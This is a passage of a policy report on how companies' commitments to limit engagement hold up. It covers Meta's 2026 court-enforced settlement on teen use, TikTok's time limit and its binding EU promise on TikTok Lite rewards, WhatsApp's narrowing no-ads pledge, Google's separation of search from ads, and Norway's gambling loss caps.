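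Evidence at the trial suggests that legal risk also affected what Meta's executives saw. In a chat from July 2023, wellbeing staff complained that lawyers were removing data from the slides for the meeting with Mosseri, including the finding that teenagers saw content about eating disorders at 2.5 times the rate of adults. One employee guessed that the lawyers did not want "a paper trail" to leaders who might have to testify. She later passed on a company lawyer's instruction that the slides create no "litigation exposure risk" for Mosseri. Mosseri testified that he had not known of this and had never encouraged staff to bring him less information. Fogu said the team had moved the deleted material to later in the presentation.

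The states obtained the full chat only during the trial, on the day they showed it to the jury. Meta had withheld parts of it as confidential legal advice, but Gonzalez Rogers decided that the lawyers had been giving business advice. Volichenko testified that staff routinely put a legal-privilege label on anything the company would not want the public to see. This is one former employee's claim, but the ruling on the chat makes it more plausible. Outsiders did not learn how few teenagers used Take a Break until nearly five years after its launch. They learned it through a lawsuit in which the states could compel Meta to produce documents and a former employee to testify, while ordinary users had no comparable way to check.

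### What the settlement requires

Meta signed a settlement on August 25, the day Mosseri first took the stand. The states announced it on August 26, and Gonzalez Rogers approved it the same day after questioning the lawyers about its details, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. It took effect on August 27. The settlement is a consent judgment, which is entered as a court order, so its restrictions are binding rather than a matter of company policy, as JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) points out.

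Users under 18 get a combined limit of two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram, and a block on both apps from midnight to 6 a.m. Only a parent can lift either restriction. Unlike a reminder, the daily limit is what the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison secures sweeping measures from Meta to protect children* (2026) calls a "hard cap".

| | Take a Break, 2021 | Teen accounts, 2024 | Settlement, 2026 |
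|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Off | On | On |
| When time runs out | The app suggests a pause | The app suggests a pause | Access ends for the day |
| Who can switch it off | The teenager | The teenager, with a parent's consent if under 16 | A parent |
| Who can see internal data on it | Meta | Meta | Meta and an independent auditor |
| Who can enforce it | Nobody | Nobody | A federal court |

*Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) lists the other product changes. By default, Meta must hold back notifications to users under 18 from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., and from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. during the school year. It may not show them filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, or the number of likes or reactions on posts. The ban on like counts makes Project Daisy mandatory for minors, five years after Instagram decided against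 hiding the counts by default. Meta must also answer 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours. Finally, it must improve its methods for detecting users under 18, who could otherwise escape all the limits by claiming to be adults, and for removing those under 13.

The settlement also requires Meta to offer teenagers a feed that no algorithm has personalized, but they have to opt in, which was also the weakness of the original Take a Break. Given what happened to that reminder, few teenagers are likely to choose the feed unless Meta promotes it, and Meta has little reason to do so.

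### How much Meta pays, and to whom

News reports give several totals for the settlement because part of the money is conditional. Scientific American reports that Meta will pay about $12.7 billion over ten years, and a further $5.3 billion only if YouTube and TikTok accept similar restrictions and each match that sum. The two amounts add up to $18 billion, the figure in the Associated Press report carried by Newsday (2026).

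The lower totals are also maximums. *Meta agrees to settle social media addiction case for up to $16.8B* (Clausen and Fernandez, 2026) reported its figure from court records on the morning of the announcement. The Minnesota attorney general put the maximum at $17.1 billion, and California's attorney general rounded it to $17 billion. The remaining differences probably depend on which payments each total includes. They matter less than the conditional $5.3 billion, which Meta may never owe.

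The numbers of states differ because they refer to different groups.

| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 4 | States whose claims were on trial in Oakland |
| 29 | States in the joint federal lawsuit at the time of the trial |
| 47 | States that settled |
| 51 | Attorneys general who settled: 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories |

California's list of participants confirms the last two figures and includes every state except Florida, New Mexico and Texas. News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026) also counts 47 states. Law360 links the $17.1 billion to the 29 states that had sued, although the money goes to the larger group. *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (Calvert, 2026) rounds the number to "four dozen states".

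Even the full $18 billion is less than a tenth of the roughly $200 billion that the states considered a realistic penalty if they won. The $1.4 trillion figure in many reports was Meta's own calculation of the theoretical maximum. Still, the states, suing on behalf of millions of users, secured a guaranteed $12.7 billion, more than 2,000 times the $6 million that the Los Angeles jury awarded a single injured user in March.

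### What would make Meta keep to it

The $12.7 billion settles claims about Meta's past conduct, and Meta owes it whether or not it obeys the new rules. In the inequality from the start of this report, *C* for a future breach therefore depends on what the court would add, such as fines for contempt or stricter orders. Meta pays the settlement over ten years, but that schedule does not determine how long the product restrictions last.

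Jurors had seen an internal document that listed Fogu as lead author and described how Meta responds to regulators: "Sometimes we don't comply and accept a fine." At other times, according to the document, the company complies in the most minimal or literal way. Fogu testified that he could not remember writing it. A company that thinks this way will compare the fine with the use it would regain, so a breach has to cost it more than the extra hours of teenagers' attention are worth.

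The settlement does more to raise *q*, the chance of getting caught. Any teenager or parent can see whether Instagram still opens at 1 a.m. The auditor will have wide access to Meta's information, will report regularly and can take concerns to the attorneys general, who could then go back to the judge. The judgment also forbids Meta from making false, misleading or deceptive statements about its safety features. If Instagram again advertised a reminder's success without saying how few people used it, the states could ask the judge to enforce the existing order instead of having to file a new lawsuit, as they did in 2023.

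Private plaintiffs add some pressure too. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, notes in *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) that thousands of lawsuits by individuals and school districts continue. It also wants limits on the data practices behind the apps.

In its public response, Meta (2026) asked TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same protections, arguing that they would be truly effective only if all three companies used them. Meta has an interest in this because a teenager who reaches Instagram's two-hour limit can open TikTok instead. In the smartphone experiment by Allcott and colleagues, people who limited some apps spent more than half of the time they saved on other apps on the same phone.

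The settlement accounts for this problem by tightening Meta's limits if other platforms agree to similar terms. The daily limit on Facebook and Instagram would fall from two hours to one, and the night block would extend to 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. Teenagers would then spend less time on Meta's platforms, and Meta would owe another $5.3 billion if both YouTube and TikTok met the payment conditions. Meta may be willing to accept this in exchange for equal limits on its rivals, or it may expect them to refuse. TikTok already had a voluntary time prompt for teenagers, but they can dismiss it, which makes it much closer to Take a Break than to the limit Meta has now accepted.

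## TikTok's voluntary time limit and its binding promise to the European Union

In March 2023 TikTok introduced a 60-minute daily limit for users under 18, which no court or regulator had ordered. In August 2024 it promised the European Union that it would never bring back a programme that rewarded people for watching videos, and the EU made that promise legally binding. The limit was meant to reduce time on the app but barely changed it. The promise covers only a programme that ran for less than a month in two EU countries, but anyone can check whether TikTok is keeping it.

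### A limit that teenagers could pass

TikTok turned the limit on by default, which made it nominally stronger than Instagram's original break reminder. But when TikTok announced the feature, it said that teenagers who reached the one-hour limit could keep watching by entering a passcode. They could also switch the limit off.

Most of what outsiders know about the time limit's effect comes from a faulty redaction. Kentucky sued TikTok in October 2024, after 14 attorneys general had investigated the company for more than two years. The state blacked out passages of its complaint about TikTok's internal documents because it had agreed to keep them confidential. *States probed TikTok for years* (Allyn, Goodman and Kerr, 2024) reports that Kentucky Public Radio recovered the hidden text by copying and pasting it. A judge then sealed the whole complaint. The passages contain allegations by a state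 that was suing TikTok and chose which documents to quote.

Kentucky alleges that TikTok tested the prompt and found that teenagers' average use fell from 108.5 minutes a day to 107, according to ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*. That is a drop of 1.4%. If every teenager had stopped after an hour, the average would have been at most 60 minutes, a drop of at least 44%.

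TikTok apparently didn't want a drop that large. Kentucky says the company planned to "revisit the design" if the feature cut teenagers' use by more than 10%, or about 11 minutes a day. Even limits that adults set for themselves reduced use by 16% in the smartphone experiment by Allcott and colleagues. A company trying to reduce teenagers' screen time would have had little reason to treat a large reduction as a problem, although "revisit" might only have meant investigating an unexpected result.

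TikTok allegedly had three measures of success for the limit, and none was a reduction in teenagers' screen time. The first was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage". An executive, Zhu Wenjia, allegedly approved the feature only if its effect on TikTok's core metrics was minimal, much as leaders at Facebook and Instagram had done with their own welfare features. Allyn and colleagues quote a project manager who wrote, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent." Another employee said the goal was to contribute to daily active users and retention.

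TikTok's staff also had reason to expect a weak result. One internal document stated that minors, unlike young adults, lack the executive function to control their screen time. If so, a prompt that left the decision to teenagers was poorly suited to them.

TikTok's spokesman, Alex Haurek, replied that the complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes and takes outdated documents out of context". He pointed out that TikTok had voluntarily introduced default screen-time limits and other protections, such as private accounts by default for users under 16. His objection somewhat weakens the evidence from the quotations, since one employee's chat message does not establish what a company intended. It does less to weaken the test result, although an average can hide a benefit to a minority. If 3% of teenagers had each stopped 50 minutes earlier and the rest had ignored the prompt, the average would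 have fallen by the same 1.5 minutes.

TikTok was still citing the limit in its defense a year and a half after launching it. But the limit barely reduced use, according to the figures in the complaint, so the fact that TikTok kept it is almost no evidence of whether the company would keep a limit that worked. TikTok also hadn't promised that teenagers would spend less time on the app. It had said the tool would help them manage their time, and a teenager who enters the passcode every evening is arguably doing so. The states therefore argue that TikTok deceived the public, as other states argued about Instagram's reminder.

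### Points for watching videos

TikTok Lite is a version of the app that takes up less memory and runs on slower connections (Fortune, 2024). TikTok launched it in France and Spain in April 2024 with a rewards programme. Users earned points for tasks such as watching videos, liking them, following creators and inviting friends to join.

The rewards programme was an unusually clear case of maximizing engagement because it gave people a reason to keep watching even if they did not enjoy the videos. Most other methods rely on the product itself, by showing people something they want to see or reminding them that it is there.

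The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, challenged the programme under the Digital Services Act (DSA), a law on how online platforms must protect their users. The DSA requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, and to send the Commission a risk assessment before launching any new function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. TikTok had not sent one for TikTok Lite. The Commission was concerned that the rewards could encourage addictive behavior, especially among minors, but it could open a case over the missing assessment without first proving that anyone had become addicted.

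The case moved quickly, as the European Commission's *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU* (2024) recounts. On April 22 the Commission opened formal proceedings and warned that it intended to suspend the programme. Two days later TikTok suspended it voluntarily. On August 5, 105 days after opening the case, the Commission closed it by accepting two commitments from TikTok:

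1. to withdraw the rewards programme from the EU permanently;
2. not to launch any other programme that would circumvent the withdrawal.

Article 71 of the DSA allows a company under investigation to offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding by a formal decision. Breaking a binding commitment is itself a breach of the DSA. If TikTok brought the programme back, the Commission would only have to show that the programme was running again, not that the points were addictive or that TikTok had assessed the risks badly.

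The commitments have no end date but apply only in the 27 EU countries. TikTok appears to have kept them. The Commission issued three sets of preliminary findings against TikTok in 2026, and none concerned rewards. This evidence is indirect, but a regulator investigating the company so closely would probably have noticed an app that again gave people points for watching.

### Why the EU promise is easier to check

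Anyone in the EU with a phone can install TikTok Lite and see whether it offers points for watching videos. Finding out whether the 60-minute prompt reduces use requires an A/B test, which TikTok can run whenever it likes. Outsiders learned the result of TikTok's test only because Kentucky had the power to demand the company's documents and then failed to redact them properly.

Companies can also leave this result out when they describe their tools. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) found that TikTok, in the risk assessment it published under the DSA in 2025, measured its tools for users by how many people adopted them, not by what the tools achieved. Instagram had likewise advertised the share of teenagers who kept its reminder on.

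The second commitment is harder to check than the first, because "circumvent" needs interpretation. A copy of the programme under a new name would clearly break it. A voucher for inviting friends might or might not, since invitations were only one of the tasks that earned points. But everyone could at least see the disputed feature.

The penalty also discourages a breach. Fines under the DSA can reach 6% of a company's annual worldwide revenue. Suppose that Europe brings in a fifth of TikTok's revenue and that reviving the programme would raise European revenue by 5%. TikTok would then gain 1% of its worldwide revenue each year. If it faced the maximum fine, it would have a financial reason to keep its promise as long as the yearly chance of getting caught was above about 17%. If the Commission imposed only a third of the maximum, the threshold would be 50%. For a public rewards programme,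 the chance of getting caught is close to 100%.

The promise is credible, but TikTok probably gave up little by making it. The company withdrew a new programme from a few markets before many people could have formed a habit of using it, and it did not change its main app, where Europeans were already spending their time.

### What the promise leaves free

The commitments do not limit how long anyone spends on TikTok. They allow infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and a feed that adapts to how long people watch each video. TikTok can also keep offering TikTok Lite without the rewards.

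The Commission had been investigating those features since February 19, 2024, two months before it opened the case on TikTok Lite. It issued its first findings almost two years later.

| Subject | Date of findings or commitments | Changes the Commission obtained or wants | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok Lite rewards | August 2024 | Permanent withdrawal from the EU | Closed, with binding commitments |
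| Addictive design | February 2026 | Effective breaks, less infinite scroll, a changed recommender system | Preliminary findings |
| Minors' accounts | July 2026 | Protection of children's accounts from strangers | Preliminary findings |
| "For You" feed | November 2026 | Less reliance on viewing time, more on stated preferences | Preliminary findings |

The February findings in the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) are relevant to the 60-minute prompt. After reviewing TikTok's internal data and documents, the Commission concluded that the app's time-management tools did not seem to help users control their use of it, because the tools were "easy to dismiss" and added little friction. It thought parental controls might fail too, since parents need time and skill to set them up. It also criticized TikTok for ignoring signs of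 compulsive use, including how much time minors spent on the app at night and how often users opened it.

These findings partly support Kentucky's account. Like Kentucky, the Commission is accusing TikTok, but it did not have to rely on the documents Kentucky selected. It wants TikTok to change the basic design of the service, for example by disabling infinite scroll over time and introducing effective screen-time breaks, including at night. TikTok said it would contest the findings (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*).

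The July findings were mainly about privacy. *EU finds TikTok violates its digital rule book* (McNeil, 2026) also reports a Commission estimate that 7% of children aged 12 to 15 spend four to five hours a day on TikTok.

In November the Commission found that TikTok had not properly assessed or reduced the risk of "rabbit holes" in its "For You" feed, the app's main stream of recommended videos. In a rabbit hole, someone who watches a video about sadness or weight loss gets many more like it. Hundreds of these videos in a row may be harmful even if each one is harmless and within TikTok's rules. Chan (2026), in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*, reports that regulators want TikTok to stop relying on viewing time to recommend videos and to give more weight to users' explicitly stated preferences. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate".

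This demand goes much further than the ban on rewards. TikTok uses viewing time as one signal to predict what will keep a person watching, so a feed that ignored it might well hold people's attention less effectively. The demand would also be harder to enforce, because users cannot see which signals produced their feed. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* that Commission officials nevertheless said they had enough evidence without access to the exact algorithm. They had TikTok's internal records and had studied about 20,000 videos with advice from mental health and system-design specialists. They found that tapping "not interested" stops working after a while and that refreshing the feed helps only briefly. They kept their testing methods secret so that platforms could not prepare for them.

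Even a safeguard that works may not reach everyone. Martin also describes an internal TikTok review, first reported by Bloomberg, which found that the company had used about 10% of its users as a control group. It withheld from them changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. Companies need control groups to learn whether a change works, but the people in them cannot tell that they lack the protection.

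As of early November 2026, more than two and a half years after opening its investigation, the Commission had not issued a final decision on any of the three sets of findings. TikTok can examine the evidence and reply before the Commission decides. If the Commission confirms the breaches, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of annual revenue. Neither TikTok nor ByteDance publishes its global revenue, so outsiders cannot calculate the maximum fine. In September the Commission also proposed the KIDS Act, which would forbid platforms to rely solely on engagement signals when recommending content to children.

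### A binding time limit in Alabama

The US state of Alabama obtained a binding limit on teenagers' time on TikTok before the EU did. TikTok settled with the state on September 25, 2026, three days before a trial was due to start. ABC News' *TikTok settles lawsuit with Alabama for at least $100 million* (2026) lists a two-hour daily limit for teenagers in the state and a ban on use from midnight to 6 a.m. The app must also prompt them to pause after 15 minutes of continuous use, and again after 60 and 90 minutes.

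The new limit is twice as long as the voluntary one. A teenager who watched for 107 minutes a day, the average in TikTok's alleged test, would never reach it, so it mainly affects heavier users. The terms resemble those Meta accepted a month earlier, but *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions* (Keller, 2026) calls TikTok's product commitments "pretty weak" by comparison.

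She also describes an unusual arrangement in which TikTok pays Alabama $116.2 million up front and another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general settle. Alabama therefore has a financial reason to want other states to settle, even if they could win stricter limits by going to trial.

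## WhatsApp's promise of no advertising and Google's separation of search from ads

A promise about how a company earns money affects more of a product than break reminders or time limits do, because revenue influences most later decisions about the product. WhatsApp promised its users that it would carry no advertising, as Anthropic now promises for Claude. Google promised that advertisers' money would not affect its search results. Both promises are old enough to show how such commitments hold up over time.

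### A dollar a year instead of ads

Jan Koum and Brian Acton founded WhatsApp in 2009, after a combined 20 years at Yahoo, where part of their work was selling ads. Users got their first year free and then paid $1 a year. Koum kept a note from Acton taped to his desk that read "No Ads! No Games! No Gimmicks!", according to *WhatsApp Milestone* by Sequoia Capital, which had invested in the company.

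In June 2012 Koum explained the policy in a statement that Mother Jones' *WhatsApp, Bought by Facebook for $19 Billion, Promotes a Radical Anti-Corporate Message* (2014) reprints in full. His main argument was that many engineers at companies that sell ads work on collecting and sorting personal data, and all they produce is a slightly different banner on someone's screen. WhatsApp's engineers could fix bugs instead, because its users paid for the service.

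Koum's promise of no advertising was not a promise to limit engagement. In the same statement, he wrote that he wanted WhatsApp to be "the product that keeps you awake" and the one people reach for in the morning. In 2014, according to Sequoia, 72% of WhatsApp's monthly users opened it every day, compared with 10% to 20% for a typical service. Most of them were probably just reading messages from friends.

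### What Facebook paid and what users heard

Facebook (2014) announced in February that it would buy WhatsApp for $4 billion in cash, about $12 billion in shares, and a further $3 billion in stock for WhatsApp's founders and employees over four years. WhatsApp had 450 million monthly users, so Facebook was paying about $42 for each. At WhatsApp's fee of $1 a year, earning that back would have taken 42 years, even if every user paid and the service cost nothing to run. Facebook may also have wanted to keep other companies from buying a fast-growing rival, but at that price it was unlikely to be satisfied with the fee for long.

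In an announcement on the day of the sale, carried by Gadgets 360, Koum told users that nothing would change for them and that they could still count on "absolutely no ads interrupting your communication". Sequoia wrote that Facebook had given the founders the same assurance. A month later, in WhatsApp's *Setting the record straight*, Koum wrote, "Our principles will not change," and called speculation to the contrary irresponsible.

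He may have been sincere, but the decision was now Facebook's. Acton later said he could not even have blocked the sale, because he held a minority stake and had investors to consider, according to Fortune (2019). Users who trusted the founders were relying on people who could lose control of the company.

### How the wording narrowed

WhatsApp dropped its fee in January 2016. WhatsApp (2016) explained that many users had no debit or credit card and worried about losing contact with friends and family after the free year. It planned to test tools that businesses could use to reach their customers, so that a bank, for example, could warn of a suspicious payment. Dropping the fee helped people who could not pay, but it removed the revenue that Koum had offered as the alternative to ads.

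The promise itself became narrower over the following years.

| Date | What WhatsApp ruled out |
|---|---|
| February 2014 | "absolutely no ads interrupting your communication" |
| January 2016 | "third-party ads" |
| August 2016 | "third-party banner ads" |
| December 2019 | "third-party banner ads", unless it updated the policy first |
| July 2025 | Ads in the chat list and in personal messages |

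A banner is only one ad format, so from August 2016 WhatsApp's wording no longer excluded ads among friends' photo updates, which it introduced nine years later. The privacy policy that WhatsApp (2019) published weakened the promise further. It said the company had "no intention" of introducing banner ads, but would update the policy if it ever did. That committed the company to changing a document before changing the product. Schelling's point about vague commitments applies here, since each revision gave the company a better excuse for the next step. Its lawyers may have chosen the words out of ordinary caution, with no plan in mind.

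Both founders still worked at WhatsApp in August 2016, so their departure cannot explain the early narrowing. They also did not prevent a larger change that month. Koum had told users in 2012 that their data was not "even in the picture", but WhatsApp now announced that it would connect their phone numbers with Facebook's systems, partly so that Facebook could show them more relevant ads on its own service. WhatsApp could then help its owner sell advertising without showing ads itself.

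### What the founders gave up

Acton left in 2017 and Koum in 2018, after disputes with Facebook over advertising and data, according to Fortune (2025). Acton had suggested charging people a small fee once they had sent or received a certain number of messages, but Facebook's managers refused. He later said that a billion users paying $1 each bring in $1 billion a year, while companies such as Facebook "want multibillions of dollars". He left before receiving his last $850 million in stock.

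The Next Web reports that the founders' contract let them collect all their stock at once if Facebook started making money from the app without their consent. Acton never used the clause. It was a weak penalty for breaking the promise. If it covered the stock due over four years, Facebook would only have handed over sooner what it had already agreed to pay, and after the four years it would have lost nothing. The clause also compensated the founders but gave users no rights.

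Acton's decision to give up $850 million is strong evidence that he was sincere, but it did not bind Facebook, which kept the money and no longer had him as an internal opponent.

Even so, the ads did not follow immediately. Facebook had planned in 2018 to put them in Status, the part of WhatsApp where people post photos and videos that disappear after a day. In January 2020, *Facebook decides to keep WhatsApp ad-free… for now* (Ker, 2020) reported that the company had dropped the idea for the time being. Smartprix's *WhatsApp Ads* attributes the retreat to privacy concerns among users and regulators. If that is right, fear of a backlash kept WhatsApp free of ads for several years after the people who made the promise had left.

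### Ads arrive in 2025

In June 2025 WhatsApp announced ads in Status and paid promotion of channels, which are public feeds that users can follow. Both appear in the Updates tab, a separate section of the app. Under the policy that took effect that July (WhatsApp, 2025), users see no ads in their chat list or personal messages, and the company does not use message content to choose ads. It does use a person's country, language, general location and activity in the Updates tab. If users link their WhatsApp account to Facebook or Instagram, Meta can combine information from the linked accounts.

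How long the promise lasted depends on which version one counts. WhatsApp stayed free of ads for 13 years after Koum's statement and just over 11 years after the sale, but it began sharing data for Facebook's ads two and a half years after the sale. The promise of "absolutely no ads interrupting your communication" arguably still holds, since nobody has to open the Updates tab. But a user who read that sentence in 2014, next to the assurance that nothing would change, would hardly have expected ads anywhere in the app.

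Meta kept advertising out of WhatsApp for eleven years. The app now has nearly 3 billion users, according to City St George's, and Meta gave up significant revenue by not showing them ads, though nobody outside the company can say how much. It still earned money from businesses that used WhatsApp to reach customers.

Users can see that their chats contain no ads, and many would complain immediately if one appeared, but they have no way to check how Meta uses their data. WhatsApp may amend the 2025 policy by giving notice, as it did with earlier policies.

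### The promise had little legal force

In 2014, before Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp closed, Jessica Rich, who led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), told both companies in a letter that some of WhatsApp's promises were binding. The letter is attached to EPIC and CDD's *Complaint, Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2016). Rich quoted Koum's sentence about ads, but her requirements concerned data. The companies needed users' active consent before using data they already had in ways that broke the promises WhatsApp made when it collected the data. For new data, she only recommended letting users opt out or reminding them that they could stop using WhatsApp. Nothing in the letter prevented Facebook from putting ads in the app.

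Facebook was already under an FTC order over earlier privacy promises, and breaking it could cost up to $16,000 per violation. If each affected user had counted as a violation, the penalty for a million users would have been $16 billion, close to the price of WhatsApp. But Rich noted that the letter gave her own views and not necessarily the Commission's. When WhatsApp began sharing data in 2016, it gave existing users 30 days to opt out instead of asking them to opt in. EPIC and the Center for Digital Democracy (CDD), another advocacy group, complained that this was what Rich had warned against, but the FTC brought no case.

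In 2017 the European Commission fined Facebook €110 million for misleading regulators during their review of the WhatsApp purchase. Facebook had told them that it could not reliably match WhatsApp accounts with Facebook accounts. The fine was well under 1% of what Facebook paid for WhatsApp. It was only for the false statement, and Facebook could go on matching the accounts.

WhatsApp's founders could have made a stronger commitment. The Center for Digital Democracy argued in *EPIC & CDD file follow-up Whatsapp complaint at FTC* that the founders could not guarantee what Facebook would eventually do, and asked them to accept a voluntary 20-year consent decree with the FTC. The decree would have made WhatsApp's privacy practices enforceable no matter who owned or ran the company. The founders could have demanded a decree as a condition of the sale, but they never entered into one. A decree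 might have lowered the sale price, which is also why it would have been a believable commitment.

### Google's founders on advertising

Sergey Brin and Larry Page described the danger of advertising before they had a company. In *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (1998), the academic paper that introduced Google, they reported that their prototype's top result for "cellular phone" was a study of how phone calls distract drivers. They argued that a search engine that took money for phone ads would have trouble justifying that result to its advertisers. They expected engines funded by advertising to be "inherently biased towards the advertisers". They also noted that the better a search engine is, the fewer ads people need to find what they want.

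Google started selling ads two years later and responded to its founders' own warning by keeping ads separate from search results. Before Google went public in 2004, Page and Brin promised in a letter to investors that its search results were "unbiased and objective" and that it took no payment for them. Advertisers could buy only labeled space near the results.

That arrangement protects the order of the results. It does not stop managers from asking the search team to help with revenue in other ways, and in 2019 they did. *The Man Who Killed Google Search* (2024), by Ed Zitron, reconstructs what happened from internal emails made public as exhibits in the US government's antitrust case against Google, which went to trial in 2023. In February 2019, Google's advertising executives declared a "code yellow", an internal alarm, because search revenue was falling short of the quarter's target.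 More searches mean more chances to show ads, so the search team came under pressure to increase the number of queries.

Ben Gomes, the head of search, objected. He accepted that Google should want more users and more queries, but wrote that his team was "getting too involved with ads for the good of the product and company." He pointed out that Google could easily increase queries in ways that hurt users, such as by turning off spelling correction or ranking improvements. Search users mostly want to finish and leave, but those who get poor results search again, and a measure of engagement based on queries counts the second search as growth.

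The pressure continued that May, when Jerry Dischler, a senior advertising executive, asked colleagues to consider undoing a change to Google's Chrome browser that had reduced the number of searches. He mentioned the sales team's quota and the likely effect on the share price. In 2020 Google gave responsibility for search to Prabhakar Raghavan, who had been running advertising, and Gomes moved to its education products.

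Google rejects Zitron's interpretation. In 2024 it said that its ads systems do not affect the unpaid results, and called his suggestion that a March 2019 ranking update had lowered their quality "baseless speculation". The emails do not prove his claim about the update. Gomes listed harmful ways to increase the number of queries in order to argue against them, and no exhibit shows that Google adopted any. But Google's reply doesn't address Gomes's complaint, because even if the ads systems never affected the results, the people who design search could still have been working towards a number chosen for its effect on ad revenue.

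WhatsApp's promise weakened under a new owner. Brin and Page held a majority of Google's shareholder votes throughout, but a quarterly revenue target was enough to create the pressure they had predicted. Google did not have to reword its promise, which had only ever covered payment for placement in search results.

Google had little reason to fear losing customers if the quality of its search results declined. When Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, he cited a 2020 study in which the company found that it would not lose search revenue even if it made its results significantly worse.

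### Whether advertising paid for free access

Advertising also lets people use a service without paying, which is OpenAI's argument for ads in ChatGPT. This benefit is very large for search. In *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019) asked Americans to choose between keeping a service and giving it up for various sums. The median person would have needed about $17,500 to go without search engines for a year. Many people who value search that highly could not have paid much for it, so a subscription-funded Google would probably have served fewer of them.

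That figure measures the value of having search at all, not whether users gain from the extra queries that Google's advertising executives wanted in 2019. Google could have continued to fund free search with ads while judging the search team by how quickly people found what they needed. Users would have kept nearly all of the benefit, and Google would have given up some revenue.

WhatsApp is a weaker example for defenders of advertising. In the same research, students in the Netherlands would have needed a median of roughly €536 to give up WhatsApp for a month, far more than for Facebook, and WhatsApp carried no ads at the time. It had become free in 2016 and stayed free and without ads for nine years. Privacy International's *What the app?* is right that private messaging is costly to run and that people are not used to paying for it. But fees from businesses covered part of the cost, and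 Meta, which earned most of its money from ads on Facebook and Instagram, could afford the rest. A messaging company without such an owner might have had to choose between ads and a fee much sooner.

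## Limits on gambling and video games set by law or by a state owner

A company that voluntarily limits use can later drop the limit, and until then it may lose customers to rivals that have none. Norway and China instead impose limits on some companies. Norway caps how much people can lose at its state-owned gambling company, and China restricts how long children can play any company's online games.

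### Norway's cap on losses

Norsk Tipping started with a weekly pools coupon in 1948 and now runs lotteries, sports betting and an online casino called KongKasino. The state owns the whole company, which had about 73% of the Norwegian gambling market in 2024 (Lexander and Kessel, 2026, *Regjeringen foreslår lovendring for å la Norsk Tipping drive lovlig nettpoker*). Its profit in 2025 was NOK 7.7 billion, according to the minutes of its annual meeting (Regjeringen.no, 2026, *Protokoll fra Norsk Tippings generalforsamling 14. april 2026*). The profits go to sport, culture and voluntary organisations, so many clubs and charities, rather than private shareholders, gain when people gamble more.

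In 2016 Norsk Tipping became the first betting company in the world with a compulsory limit on total losses across all its games, according to Public Gaming's *Norsk Tipping lowers the loss limit for customers*. Players must set their own monthly limit, up to NOK 20,000 (about $2,000). The company can apply the limit across games because players need a personal account for everything except paper scratch cards.

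Norsk Tipping has since tightened the limit for young adults. In June 2023 it lowered the monthly maximum to NOK 2,000 for players under 20. Norsk Tipping (2025) announced that the maximum would fall in February 2025 to NOK 3,000 for players aged 20 and 21 and to NOK 5,000 for those aged 22 to 24.

These caps directly affect few people. Of about 30,000 customers under 20, only about 2,000 had lost more than NOK 2,000 in any month of the year before the 2023 cut. Among all 2.35 million customers, just over 5,100 lose more than NOK 10,000 in a given month, according to *Ansvarlegheit og kanalisering hos Norsk Tipping og Norsk Rikstoto* (2026) by Lotteritilsynet, the Norwegian gambling regulator. But even if each of them lost only NOK 10,000 a month, their losses would come to NOK 612 million a year, equal to 8% of the company's profit.

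Norsk Tipping nevertheless phones its heaviest spenders to get them to think about how much they gamble. *Reaching Out to Big Losers* describes a randomized trial with 1,003 matched customers in each of three groups. Over the following year, expected losses (what players would lose on average, given the odds of the games they chose) fell by 30% among those assigned to a phone call, 13% among those assigned to a letter and 7% among those not contacted. A company owned by private investors would have had trouble justifying calls that reduced expected losses by about 23 percentage points more than no contact did.

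Nobody ran a similar trial of the loss cap, so its effect is harder to isolate. The average casino player now loses less each month, which Lotteritilsynet partly credits to the lower limits for young players. But the number of casino players doubled to 400,000 in about five years, and the average could have fallen partly because many of the new players play only occasionally.

### Whether gamblers move to foreign sites

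A gambler who reaches the Norwegian limit can open an account with an unlicensed foreign casino. Soon after the cap came in, Auer, Reiestad and Griffiths surveyed 2,352 of Norsk Tipping's online customers. *Attitude Towards Deposit Limits and Relationship with Their Account-Based Data* reports that very few said they played elsewhere after reaching their limit, and that four-fifths liked the cap. However, a survey of current customers misses anyone who has left altogether, and some respondents may not have admitted to using an unlicensed site.

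Norsk Tipping estimates that its share of the online casino market rose from 62% in 2023 to 65% in 2025, which suggests that its limits have not driven most players away. Norway also makes it harder for players to switch to foreign gambling sites by blocking the sites, banning their advertising and forbidding banks to process their payments.

Calls to the national gambling helpline are less reassuring. In 2025, online casino games were the main or only problem in 422 first-time conversations. Of those callers, 273 mentioned only foreign operators, 110 mentioned both a foreign operator and Norsk Tipping, and 15 mentioned only Norsk Tipping. If Norsk Tipping really has 65% of the market, foreign casinos account for far more than their share of the problems reported to the helpline. Their games may be more harmful, or people with a gambling problem may move to them because Norsk Tipping limits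 their losses. The cap may therefore work best for people who would not have lost much more without it.

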